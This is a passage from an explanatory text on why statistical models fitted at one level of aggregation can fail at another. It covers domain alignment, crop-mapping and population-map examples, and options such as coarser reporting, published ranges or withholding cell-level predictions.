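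Alignment can also do harm by removing real and useful differences between levels. In the country with equally good soil, fertiliser use varies three times as much among farms as among districts, and a straight line fitted at one level works perfectly at the other. A discriminator could tell farms from districts by how far their fertiliser use is from the average. To make the two levels indistinguishable, the extractor could discard the amount and keep only whether a unit is above or below average, since the share of units above average is the same at both levels.

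The model would then predict 1.7 extra sacks for every farm above the average, although such farms harvest 5 extra on average. This perfect alignment would add 26 to the mean squared error of a model that needed no repair. A moderate value of s would add less error, but the modeller cannot choose it directly without outcomes at the finer level.

Matching the inputs cannot correct a changed relation either. In the earlier example of a country where fertiliser use varies mostly between districts, the inputs are already similar at both levels, so alignment changes almost nothing and the slope is still wrong for farms. Stronger alignment cannot reveal the mistake because the discriminator receives no harvest data. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, alignment reduces D but can leave λ unchanged or increase it.

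Crop-mapping tests showed similar limits when the region changed but the level of aggregation did not. *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (2025) compared transfers to increasingly different regions. In the moderately different region, the unadjusted model was often less than 50% accurate for corn. Alignment substantially improved accuracy for corn and soybean but reduced it for all other land. In the most different region, alignment improved accuracy for the two crops, but the results remained unreliable and accuracy for other land fell sharply.

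### Reporting at a coarser level, or not at all

A model that fails for single units may still work for groups of them. In the Namibian simulation, the population map placed far fewer people in empty cells when the cells were 300 metres wide instead of 100. Publishing the larger cells would remove most of that error, but slums were still undercounted in larger cells, so the modeller has to test each level before publishing it.

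The level of the test should also match the level of the decision. *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting* (2026) models Brazilian soybean yields by municipality but reports its performance for the country as a whole. That suits a grain trader who needs a forecast of the national harvest. A bank lending to farmers in one municipality would need a separate test of the municipal forecasts.

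Another option is to publish a range, which is useful when every value in it leads to the same decision. Suppose field trials show that one more bag of fertiliser adds between 0.5 and 2 sacks of grain. If a bag costs as much as three sacks, the farmer should not buy it, and a more precise estimate would not change that decision. If it costs as much as one sack, the range does not show whether to buy, and a single figure from a district model would only hide that uncertainty.

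The same reasoning can make a fine-scale prediction unnecessary. A vaccination campaign can order 600 doses for a census unit of 600 people without knowing how many live in each cell. It needs the cell figures only to divide the doses among its teams. Instead of relying on those figures, it could keep some doses in reserve and distribute them as the teams report back.

If the modeller decides not to publish predictions for some cells, leaving them blank is better than filling them with the district average, because people who download a map with 100-metre cells will reasonably assume that each value describes its own cell.

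The main objection to withholding predictions is that planners still have to act. Without a map, they may assume that people or cases are spread evenly, which is also a prediction and often a worse one. In the malaria simulations by Arambepola and colleagues, the model was more accurate than an even rate in more than half of the runs, even in the difficult settings.

Refusing particular uses therefore makes more sense than refusing the whole model. If a survey team uses a doubtful map to decide where to count people, a mistake in the map wastes a trip, but the visit corrects the error. But an aid agency that uses the same map to decide which settlements get food may never discover an error, because nobody visits the places the map left out.
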